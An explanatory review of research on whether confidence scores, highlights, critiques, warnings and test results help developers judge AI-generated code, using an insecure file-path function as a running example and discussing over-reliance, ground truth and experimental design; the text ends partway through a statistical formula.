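# Do Quality Scores and Explanations Help Developers Judge AI-Generated Code? Study Designs, Measures and Findings

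## Quality signals and the decision to accept generated code

Software developers now get much of their code from AI systems, in pieces that range from a single line to a change across many files. Someone has to decide whether to accept each piece. Tool makers try to help by showing *quality signals* next to the code, such as a probability that it is correct, highlighting on doubtful parts, a written review, or test results. Researchers have run experiments with programmers to find out whether these signals help them tell good code from bad or only make them more confident.

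Take a small case. A developer asks an assistant for a Python function that opens a file, provided the file lies inside a directory called `/safedir`. The assistant returns this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function is short and readable, and it handles ordinary input correctly. It opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`. But it compares only the first characters of the path. Two dots in a file path mean "go up one directory", so `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes the check and the operating system opens `/etc/passwd`. A sound version would work out the path's real location before comparing it.

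The developer can accept, edit or reject the function. The task and the fault come from an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023). One participant received a function with this kind of check and used it unchanged.

### Seven signals on one function

A tool could put any of the following beside `open_safe` (the wordings are invented).

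| Quality signal | What the developer might see | Explanatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "91% likely to be correct" | No |
| Highlighted tokens | `startswith` shaded as uncertain | Partly: a place, no reason |
| Verdict with reasons | "Incorrect: the check compares text and never resolves the path" | Yes |
| Critique | "`/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through line 2. Resolve the path first. Consider raising an error instead of returning None" | Yes |
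| Warning | "AI-generated code may contain security flaws" | No |
| Comment | "Opens a file only if it lies inside /safedir" | Borderline |
| Test result | "4 of 4 tests passed" | No, unless a failing test displays the input that broke the code |

An *explanatory signal* is a quality signal that also locates a problem or gives the reason for the tool's verdict. This helps developers because they can check a reason. Anyone who reads the critique can try the offending path in a few seconds, but a score of 91% gives them nothing to try. Comments are harder to classify because they describe what the code supposedly does without judging it, yet readers easily take them as assurance and researchers often study them as explanations.

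Any of these signals can be wrong. The comment in the table is false, and the four tests could all pass if none of them contains two dots. A score is *calibrated* if its stated probability matches how often the code is right, but *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports systematic overconfidence across several code-writing models, which grew worse when the code belonged to a larger project. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites that a model wrote for generated code caught at most about 30% of the faults, even when the model received inputs that triggered the fault and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. Developers therefore still have to decide how much weight to give a passing test.

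### Four outcomes, and who decides what is right

If we leave editing aside for a moment, a decision about generated code can end in four ways.

| | The code is right | The code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer accepts** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **Developer rejects** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI output, or following AI advice, when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the output, or ignoring the advice, when it is right. Editing the output can amount to accepting or rejecting either right or wrong output, depending on whether the edit removes the fault, misses it or adds a new one. Edits often matter. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 87% of the secure answers from people with an assistant differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

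A quality signal gives the developer a second thing to rely on, in addition to the code itself. If a tool flags a good function as faulty and the developer rejects it, the developer has under-relied on the code and over-relied on the signal, so a study has to state which of the two it is counting.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the tool's actual reliability. It can't be judged from a single decision, because a developer whose assistant is right 95 times in 100 may sensibly accept a function after a quick look, even if that function turns out to be wrong. Rejecting all generated code is no better calibrated than accepting all of it. A developer who rejects everything never over-relies on the tool but loses all the good code, so the usual formulas for reliance count both accepting bad code and rejecting good code as errors.

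To fill in the table, a study needs *ground truth*, an independent standard for whether the code is correct. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a research synthesis, reports that most research on generated code measures quality as functional correctness, often by running test cases. By that standard, `open_safe` might well be correct. Perry and colleagues graded correctness and security separately, and counted an answer to this task as correct if it opened files inside the directory. The function would then be both correct and insecure, and whether a developer who accepts it has made a good decision or over-relied would depend on which grade the study uses.

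The choice has large consequences for current systems. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave 450 programming tasks to six AI coding agents and ran two hidden sets of tests on the results, one for function and one that replayed a real attack. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of each agent's solutions worked, but no agent produced code that both worked and withstood the attack on more than 25.1% of tasks. For every agent, at least roughly two thirds of the working code was vulnerable. The tasks come from known vulnerabilities, with a preference for difficult ones, and the instructions never mention security, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday code. But they suggest that problems like the one in the file-path function are not limited to older models. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a crafted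 one write outside its directory.

### How well developers judge without help

The early reference point is an experiment by Perry and colleagues, who gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 participants to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one, and everyone could search the web. The assistant group wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks analyzed. On the file-path task, 12% of the assistant group produced a secure answer, compared with 29% of the other group. On a database task, 36% of the assistant group and 7% of the other group left the program open to SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

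Yet on every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. On the file-path task, participants whose answers were insecure also trusted the assistant more, rating their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those whose answers were secure.

The comparison deserves some caution, partly because the control group had only fourteen people. When Perry and colleagues controlled for security training, student status and years of programming, the difference over all tasks fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and the difference on the file-path task alone was far from significant (p = 0.56).

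A newer experiment reached a different result about the assistant but a similar one about developers. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to write two pieces of security-related Java, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot raised the share who got the harder task working from 45% to 91% but had no significant effect on security. All the developers knew that security would count, yet none of the solutions the researchers analysed was fully secure. Few developers noticed the problems in their code. Over both tasks, they described their own solution as insecure eight times when working alone and three times when using Copilot, and that difference was not significant either. Evidently, developers can be confident in insecure code even without an AI assistant. Mousavi and colleagues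 also list two earlier user studies, one that found at most a small rise in critical flaws and one in which Copilot improved security only on the more complex problem. Whether assistants make code less secure remains unsettled, but developers often fail to see the flaws in code they have just submitted.

Those experiments mix writing code with judging it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested judging alone. An assertion is a line of code that checks some property of a function's result, and 86 Python programmers each decided whether ten AI-written assertions fitted their functions. Most of the assertions came with comments, which varied in quality. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Part of the gap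 may reflect a general tendency to say yes, which measures of discrimination are designed to remove. Either way, the person deciding whether to accept `open_safe` has the same practical problem, because they need to recognise wrong code when they see it.

Everyday habits do not obviously make up for this. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' accounts of how they had checked AI-written code mentioned running it, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running `open_safe` on a normal file would reveal nothing. The scientists' confidence in their checking had no reliable link to the methods they had used, and a stronger link to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% reported having at some point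 accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figure does not show how often this happened, and anyone who uses these tools daily has many chances to do it once. Developers who reported reading the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs.

*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, a research plan published before the main results exist, for a study of why developers skip careful reading. Drawing on earlier work, Määttä and colleagues list the ways programmers check generated code: reading it, running or testing it, using automatic code analysis, looking up documentation, and glancing at it for familiar patterns. Developers tend to avoid the time and effort of reading when finishing the task comes first, and careful evaluation can use up the time that the tool saved. They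 can also ask an AI to critique or test the code. The researchers have 163 survey responses from software professionals in Finland and plan 20 to 50 interviews. In some of these, they will ask "why" repeatedly until they can trace a preference for one way of checking to a personal value or goal.

### What reviewers said in 2026

In many projects, a developer submits a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project, and a second person makes the final decision to approve it or send it back. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests by human authors and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Of these respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten pull requests generated mainly by AI.

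Of the survey respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. Some 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving AI-authored work. The survey also asked what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time. In that case, 43.9% would block approval of an AI author's change until someone had resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human author's. Only 5.5% would approve the AI author's change and note the uncertainty, compared with 19.8% for the human author's.

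Respondents also differed in what they counted as enough evidence for human-authored and AI-authored changes. For human-authored changes, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour, at 41.0%, but this fell to 23.8% for AI-authored changes. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. More respondents reported running or inspecting tests when the author was an AI (65.0% against 52.1%), but they were less willing to accept tests as sufficient evidence, and some complained that AI-written tests were shallow.

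This is a reasonable reaction to weak tests, but it relies most on the reviewer's own judgement, which Kaufman and Murali found was close to chance on faulty assertions. The comparison is limited, because judging an assertion in an online experiment is very different from reviewing a pull request in a familiar project. Still, if reviewers now rely mainly on their own reasoning, a signal that improved that reasoning would be more useful than one that replaced it with a number.

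*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what are evidently the same 239 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had already passed continuous integration, the automatic build and tests that a project runs on every proposed change.

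| Type of change | Likely or very likely to accept, human author | Likely or very likely to accept, AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex feature logic | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

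Reviewers seem to give passing tests very different weight depending on what the tests can prove. Passing tests are nearly enough for them to accept a tidied-up variable name. The difference in how they treat human and AI authors is largest for refactoring, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing in a better way. Ordinary tests may not show whether the behaviour stayed the same. Our file-path function would count as security-sensitive code, and hardly anyone says they accept changes to such code on passing tests alone, whether a human or an AI wrote them.

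Rahman and colleagues call these gaps upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The question about AI authors always came second, and it asked about additional *human* explanation, which the question about human authors did not. The trust and evidence questions also put the human author first, on the same page, which encourages people to contrast the two. Experiments that vary only the authorship label have given mixed results.

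A more basic limit is that both papers record what people say they do, and neither gave participants code to judge. Because a questionnaire has no ground truth to compare a decision with, Rahman and colleagues describe over-reliance in terms of effort, as approving plausible code without adequate scrutiny. If reviewers do block AI-authored changes more often, this reduces over-reliance when the extra blocked changes are faulty and increases under-reliance when they are sound. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to give people code with known faults and record what they accept.

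## Three views of whether quality signals help

Researchers who design or test quality signals expect different things from them. Some think a good signal helps developers focus their limited attention on the right parts of the code. Others think signals mainly make people more likely to accept whatever the tool proposes. Still others think a signal helps only when it reduces the effort of checking the code. Much of the evidence for the last two views comes from tasks that don't involve programming.

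### Signals direct scarce attention

Nobody can read every generated line with full care, so it would help to know which lines need it. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a team could accept high-confidence code after a light review, read medium-confidence code carefully, and reject low-confidence code or change the prompt. The paper compares this to using a weather forecast. People might take a hat at a 20% chance of rain, take an umbrella at a higher chance, and catch the bus if the chance is higher still.

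This only works if the score is calibrated, and the raw scores were not. When a model gave its one-line completions an average probability above 90%, only 52% of them passed their tests. Spiess and colleagues treat the poor calibration as an engineering problem, and standard rescaling methods generally improved it.

Researchers who build critic models, which review other models' output, see a more urgent need for quality signals. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expect that even experts will soon be unable to judge model output reliably without such help, though they concede that a critic's invented bugs could mislead people.

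Developers have also asked for help. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 developers at a large technology company in July and August 2022. Each had spent the previous week noting moments when an AI coding tool pleased, disappointed or surprised them. Most of their checking was slow and manual. One needed half an hour to find a stray bracket in a long suggestion, and another found the constant switching between writing and reviewing "mentally draining". They judged the tools largely by personal experience, and bad experiences could count for more than good ones. One developer said it took three good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it.

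Wang and colleagues then showed design mock-ups to 12 other developers. One set of designs contained quality indicators: a confidence score for a whole suggestion, highlighting on the fragments where the model was least confident, and a mark showing how familiar the model was with the kind of code in a file. The other sets contained a dashboard of usage statistics and controls over what the tool suggests. The developers liked the indicators. One said the highlights would show where to look more closely, and another expected to be more careful in files marked as less familiar to the model.

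The developers also had doubts. One would accept a suggestion with a 20% score, because changing five lines is still quicker than writing the whole thing. Another worried that people would accept highly rated code without thinking and reject good code with a low rating. The designs were animated slides and nobody used them to judge code, so the sessions show what developers want but provide little evidence of whether the designs would work.

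### Signals mostly persuade

People who hold the second view think unthinking acceptance is the normal case. A fluent explanation gives the reader a reason to agree whether the tool is right or wrong. The false comment on `open_safe`, for example, reads well.

In earlier experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people it advised, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In one study, people detected deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with AI help, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. In such a setting, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

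Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to decide whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. None of the tasks used code. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people scored without help in pilot studies. Some workers had no AI, some saw its answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted supporting words or phrases, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. In some versions, workers also saw an explanation supporting the second most likely answer.

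The AI's answer and score did help. On beer reviews, people who saw them were right 89% of the time, while people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Accuracy was 88% when people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. No explanations, including those written by a person, improved accuracy significantly over the score on any task.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it either way. For book reviews, however, an explanation of the AI's answer also helped somewhat when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing".

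This is good evidence against one kind of explanation, but it doesn't show that every signal merely persuades. People with the answer and score outperformed people working alone on all three tasks. However, no group saw the answer without the score, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the score contributed.

### Signals help when they make checking cheaper

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the Bansal experiment, draw a narrower lesson from results like it. They argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

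Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a way through exists, people must trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, they can follow the line and see whether it hits a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast. Highlighting words in a review shows what influenced the AI but doesn't let people check its answer, because a review can open with praise and still be negative overall.

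Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by this standard. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they also did so without any explanation. The split is so clear that it is suspicious, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.

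They also show that even an inaccurate AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose an AI labels only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let anyone see at once whether each label is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the AI's correct labels and work out the rest, for an overall accuracy of 10% + (80% × 90%) = 82%.

It is usually easier to prove that code has a fault than to prove that it has none. If the path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through `open_safe`, the function is insecure, but a critic's failure to find such a path doesn't prove that the function is safe.

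Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using five online experiments with 731 people. The tasks used mazes, so this study didn't involve code either. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. When the AI gave an explanation, it showed its route to the exit it had picked, and the wrong routes went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

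| Experiment | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; answer alone or with a highlighted route | The route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route or a list of directions ("left, up, right") | Less over-reliance with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the route made the AI's mistake | No over-reliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
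| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the maze or type of route, with a choice between higher pay and having the route | People gave up more pay for the route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones |

(Experiments 2 and 3 reused participants from earlier ones, so the numbers add up to more than 731.)

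The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step, and the directions did not reduce over-reliance compared with showing the answer alone. It seems that an explanation can be complete and checkable in principle but still take too much effort to use. The bonus experiment also suggests that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to make, since they caught more of the AI's mistakes when a correct answer paid more.

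The zero in the third experiment is limited evidence because only 15 people saw the blue routes and the experiment was exploratory. The system also needed information about where the AI had gone wrong to colour the route, and a coding assistant with that information could fix the code instead.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account also explains the results of Bansal and colleagues. Judging a review may have been so easy that people didn't need an explanation, while the arguments for the logic questions may have been too complicated to save any work. This is plausible, but a similar account could be given afterward for almost any explanation that didn't help. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted that a highlighted route would help in medium mazes. That prediction failed, and they suggest the mazes were not hard enough. A stricter test would first measure how much effort checking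 takes, then predict where explanations will help.

Some evidence suggests that explanations meant to help people check an AI's answer can also persuade them to accept it. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report that such explanations can reduce over-reliance by making answers easier to verify. But they warn that any explanation can backfire, and cite a study in which people found explanations convincing despite contradictions and fabrications in them. The routes in the maze experiments always matched the AI's answer and exposed its mistakes, but explanations of generated code are not guaranteed to do either.

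### When checking pays

The argument about cheap checking can be put as a formula. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, describe a person who can accept an AI's answer or put in the effort to work out their own. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and the effort costs λ. If the person's own work is right with probability *a*, they should accept the AI's answer when its probability of being right is at least

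*a* − λ / (1 + β).

For a developer, the effort goes into checking the code. Suppose for now that a check always reveals whether the code is right, so that *a* = 1. Write *p* for the chance that the code is wrong, *L* for the loss from a wrong decision compared with a right one (1 + β), and *c* for the cost of checking (λ). The rule then becomes simple. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If 10% of functions like the one on the screen are wrong, and each fault takes two hours to find and repair later, the expected loss from accepting one without a check is 0.10 × 120 = 12 minutes. It is therefore worth running a two-minute test that shows whether the function is correct, but not spending 20 minutes reading it carefully.

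Each of the three views concerns a different part of this calculation. A calibrated score gives the developer a better estimate of *p*. If the score is 99%, the expected loss is only 1.2 minutes, and even the short test is not worth running. If it is 70%, the expected loss is 36 minutes, and the careful reading is worth doing. A critique that supplies a test input reduces *c*. A persuasive explanation that gives the developer nothing to check makes them underestimate *p*, so they skip checks that were worth doing.

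Checks can miss faults. If *q* is the chance that the decision is still wrong after checking, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised only about half of the faulty assertions they saw. If a careful reading also misses half of the faults, it reduces the expected loss in this example by 6 minutes instead of 12. A signal can therefore also help by making a check more reliable, even if the check takes just as long.

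The model assumes that people weigh these quantities sensibly and that they bear the loss themselves. The second assumption is doubtful for a function like `open_safe`, because the developer saves the 20 minutes but other people's files are exposed if the function is wrong.

### Where the views disagree

Experiments with programmers can help decide between these views by answering five more specific questions:

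- **Does the signal mark real errors?** The case for directing attention depends on it. If a tool highlights sound code and leaves the fault unmarked, the developer spends time in the wrong place.
- **Do explanations raise accuracy, or only trust?** Programmers may react differently from Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers, since they can often run the code and see for themselves.
- **Do automated reviews add findings, or redirect attention?** A critique may reveal a fault that the developer would have missed. It may also lead them to stop looking once they have dealt with the tool's comments.
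- **Do warnings change behaviour?** A general notice that AI-generated code may be insecure applies equally to good and bad code, and it doesn't make either easier to check. It could make people more careful, more inclined to reject everything, or neither.
- **Do cheap checks beat verdicts?** If Fok and Weld are right, developers should judge code better when they can see what it does with a telling input than when a tool simply tells them it is wrong.

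## How the experiments are designed

To answer any of these questions, researchers have to tell better judgement apart from greater caution or greater trust.

### A model experiment

Take `open_safe` again. Researchers prepare two versions, the flawed one and a repaired one. They do the same for nine other functions. Each participant judges one version of each function, five right and five wrong, in random order. Half of the participants, picked at random, also see a tool's verdict beside the code, and that verdict is sometimes mistaken. For `open_safe`, a participant could meet any of six situations:

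| | Tool says "correct" | Tool says "incorrect" | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed version** | False reassurance | Accurate alarm | How often people catch the flaw alone |
| **Repaired version** | Accurate reassurance | False alarm | How often people accept good code alone |

An experiment that leaves out any part of this table can't measure everything about how programmers judge code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to repair AI code completions, some of which had uncertain parts highlighted. Every completion deliberately contained errors. That suits a study of repair, but it can't show whether programmers would wrongly reject correct code, so a programmer who distrusted everything would have looked careful. An experiment that used only correct code couldn't detect over-reliance.

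In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine pull requests with AI reviews. The AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so someone who followed it without reading any code would have got everything right by that standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose a follow-up that combines three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations.

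Every condition in the same experiment included an AI verdict, at minimum a recommendation to accept or reject. The comparison can therefore show what explanations add to a verdict, but not whether people would have judged better without a verdict.

Random assignment matters because developers who choose to switch on a warning may already be more careful. Randomization can also have small flaws. Gao and colleagues shuffled their sets of pull requests with a common programming shortcut that makes some orders more likely than others. As a result, some pull requests appeared too often with one kind of explanation, so part of the difference between conditions may come from the pull requests themselves.

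Participants must also notice the signal. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, put a statement about AI use in the message accompanying each piece of code, but did not ask each participant afterwards whether they had seen it. If a signal has no effect in a study like this, the reason may be that some participants missed it.

Kaufman and Murali came closest to the model design. They used one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds: an exact description, one that claimed too much, one that left something out, or one that did both. Each participant saw a balanced selection of ten of the 260 combinations. The comments don't state whether the assertion is correct, so the design tests explanations but provides little evidence about scores or alarms.

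Half of the code in these experiments is wrong, which gives researchers equal chances to observe participants accepting bad code and rejecting good code. But participants who see several faults in ten minutes will probably become more suspicious than they are at work. The results are therefore a better guide to whether a score or explanation helps people tell good code from bad than to how much bad code they accept in a normal week.

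### Deciding which code is wrong

All of this depends on the ground truth, and every common source of it can mislead.

| Source | Bad code counts as right when | Good code counts as wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | No test reaches the fault | A test demands one particular solution |
| Seeded bugs | The "clean" version has a fault nobody planted | A planted change turns out to be harmless |
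| Expert labels | The experts miss the fault | The experts object to style or scope |
| Past merge decisions | The project merged a fault | The project closed the change for another reason |

Tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of. In one task from Vasconcelos and colleagues' highlighting study, the AI's code converted numbers to base 7 but added a stray zero. With the zero deleted, the code passed every test the researchers supplied but still failed on one unusual input. Eight of the 30 participants submitted code with that fault, and their submissions counted as successes because they passed the tests.

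Tests are no more reliable for larger programs. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI systems repair reported problems in open-source projects, and the projects' own tests decide whether a repair works. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generates new tests on which the passing AI repairs behave differently from the original human ones, and finds that some of the passing repairs were wrong. The benchmark had also skipped test files that the human repair left unchanged, which inflated the scores. OpenAI points out that tests may also fail an equally good solution that differs from the original, because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change.

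Seeding bugs gives researchers more control because they know where each fault is and can check whether a highlight or critique points to it. Butler and colleagues used three snippets with four, two and two planted bugs, and a fourth, AI-generated snippet with none. A snippet with no planted bugs may still contain unplanned ones, and a participant who finds one may get no credit for it. Faults that a person plants may also differ from those a model makes. Kaufman and Murali avoided this last problem by using assertions that a model had got wrong, and three of the researchers checked every item by hand.

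Expert labels can cover properties that tests miss, such as security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had two researchers independently inspect every program for five kinds of vulnerability. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion, then ran two automatic scanners to check for anything they had missed. This method is careful but slow, and the score covered only those five kinds of vulnerability.

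Experts may also consider more than whether the code works. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review AI-written changes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 of them. They would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. METR adds that, unlike human contributors, the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback. In an experiment on quality signals, using maintainers instead of tests to judge the code could therefore reverse the label on a large part of it.

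Past merge decisions are the least reliable source of evidence of code quality, although public projects contain huge numbers of them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejected AI pull requests by the reason for rejection. Only 19 were incorrect implementations and 15 were incomplete. Another 188 were rejected for reasons that concerned the pull request as a whole, such as being replaced by a different one or having been opened only as a test. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 35.7% of 353 rejections followed a visible failure by the AI, 31.2% had other causes and 33.1% had too little evidence to determine the cause. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample had no clear explanation from a reviewer.

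A researcher who treats every rejected change as wrong will count many participants' sensible decisions to accept a change as over-reliance. Gao and colleagues used merge outcomes as their ground truth, but they had only nine pull requests, so they could also check the AI's recommendations by hand.

### The same people or different people

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant works in only one condition. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant works in all of them, for example judging some functions with highlights and others without. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) explain in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that a within-subjects design yields more data per person and lets researchers compare people with themselves, which matters because programmers differ so much in skill.

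The drawback of testing each person under several conditions is that the order can affect the results. People improve with practice or get tired, and some sequences of conditions may suit them better than others. An earlier condition can also influence a later one, an effect called *carryover*. Someone who has just read a critique about two dots in a file path will look for the same problem in the next function, even without a critique. Medical researchers can wait until a drug has left the body before starting the next treatment, but a break won't make programmers unlearn what a tool has shown them.

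Varying the order from person to person spreads these effects across the conditions, but researchers still need to account for them in the analysis. Frattini and colleagues examined 67 such experiments in software engineering and found that only about 3% modelled carryover. For 47% of the possible threats to validity, the papers neither dealt with the threat nor mentioned it. All of these papers cited the guidelines for handling the problem, so experiments whose papers don't cite them probably handle it worse.

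Between-subjects designs avoid carryover between conditions but need far more people than within-subjects designs. Jost and colleagues compared separate groups of developers using no AI, a free AI tool or a paid one. Gao and colleagues also compared three conditions, but showed all three to every participant. Both teams planned for the same medium-sized effect and an 80% chance of detecting it. Jost and colleagues calculated that they needed 159 people, while Gao and colleagues calculated that they needed 34.

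Assigning participants to separate groups has its own problems. In a trial run by Jost and colleagues, one participant quit after learning that they would work without AI. In the main study, the researchers therefore told people only that it concerned programming behaviour, and did not mention the other groups. They still had to exclude 30 of the 189 people who finished, mostly for using a forbidden tool or not using the assigned one. Such exclusions can make the groups less balanced, because people who ignore the rules may differ from those who follow them.

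### Separating the signal from the person and the code

A participant may reject a function because of the signal, because they are strict, or because that function is obviously bad. A *mixed-effects model* estimates these influences together. In simplified form,

tendency to reject = baseline + effect of the signal + strictness of this person + obviousness of this function.

A fuller version lets the signal have a different effect on right and wrong code, which is the difference that matters most here.

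The terms for people and functions are *random effects*, meaning that the model treats both as samples from larger populations. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a psychology paper on reasoning, explains that this matters for test items because researchers usually want to learn about a kind of problem in general rather than the particular problems they used. Kaufman and Murali included random effects for both participants and items. Butler and colleagues had only four snippets and treated them as fixed, so their conclusions apply most securely to those four. Gao and colleagues averaged each person's decisions within a condition, which hides differences between pull requests.

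Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. To prevent this, they can *preregister* a study by publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered nine hypotheses about highlights and reported where they later changed a statistical test. Kaufman and Murali preregistered their hypotheses about comments, but noticed the large gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions only when they began to analyse the data. That gap is therefore an exploratory finding. It is large enough to take seriously, but a new study should test it. Butler and colleagues did not preregister. Partway through their study, they began to require at least one comment per review, and they adjusted for the change in their analysis.

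### How many people a study needs

Suppose that people without a signal reject 50% of wrong code, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give an approximate formula for the number of independent judgements needed in each condition:

*n* = [*z*₁ √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

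Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rejection rates and *p̄* is their average, 0.575. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a 5% chance of a false positive if the signal does nothing. The value *z*₂ = 0.842 corresponds to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these numbers,

*n* = [1.96 × 0.699 + 0.842 × 0.691]² / 0.15² ≈ 170.

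Hickey and colleagues note that halving the difference a study aims to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs, so detecting a rise from 50% to 57.5% would take about 690 judgements per condition.

Nor are 170 judgements from 34 people as informative as 170 from different people. If someone misses one fault, they are more likely to miss the next. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity on a scale from 0 (a person's judgements are unrelated) to 1 (they are all the same). Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, describe the same problem with students who share a teacher, and give the correction, known as the *design effect*:

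design effect = 1 + intraclass correlation × (judgements per person − 1).

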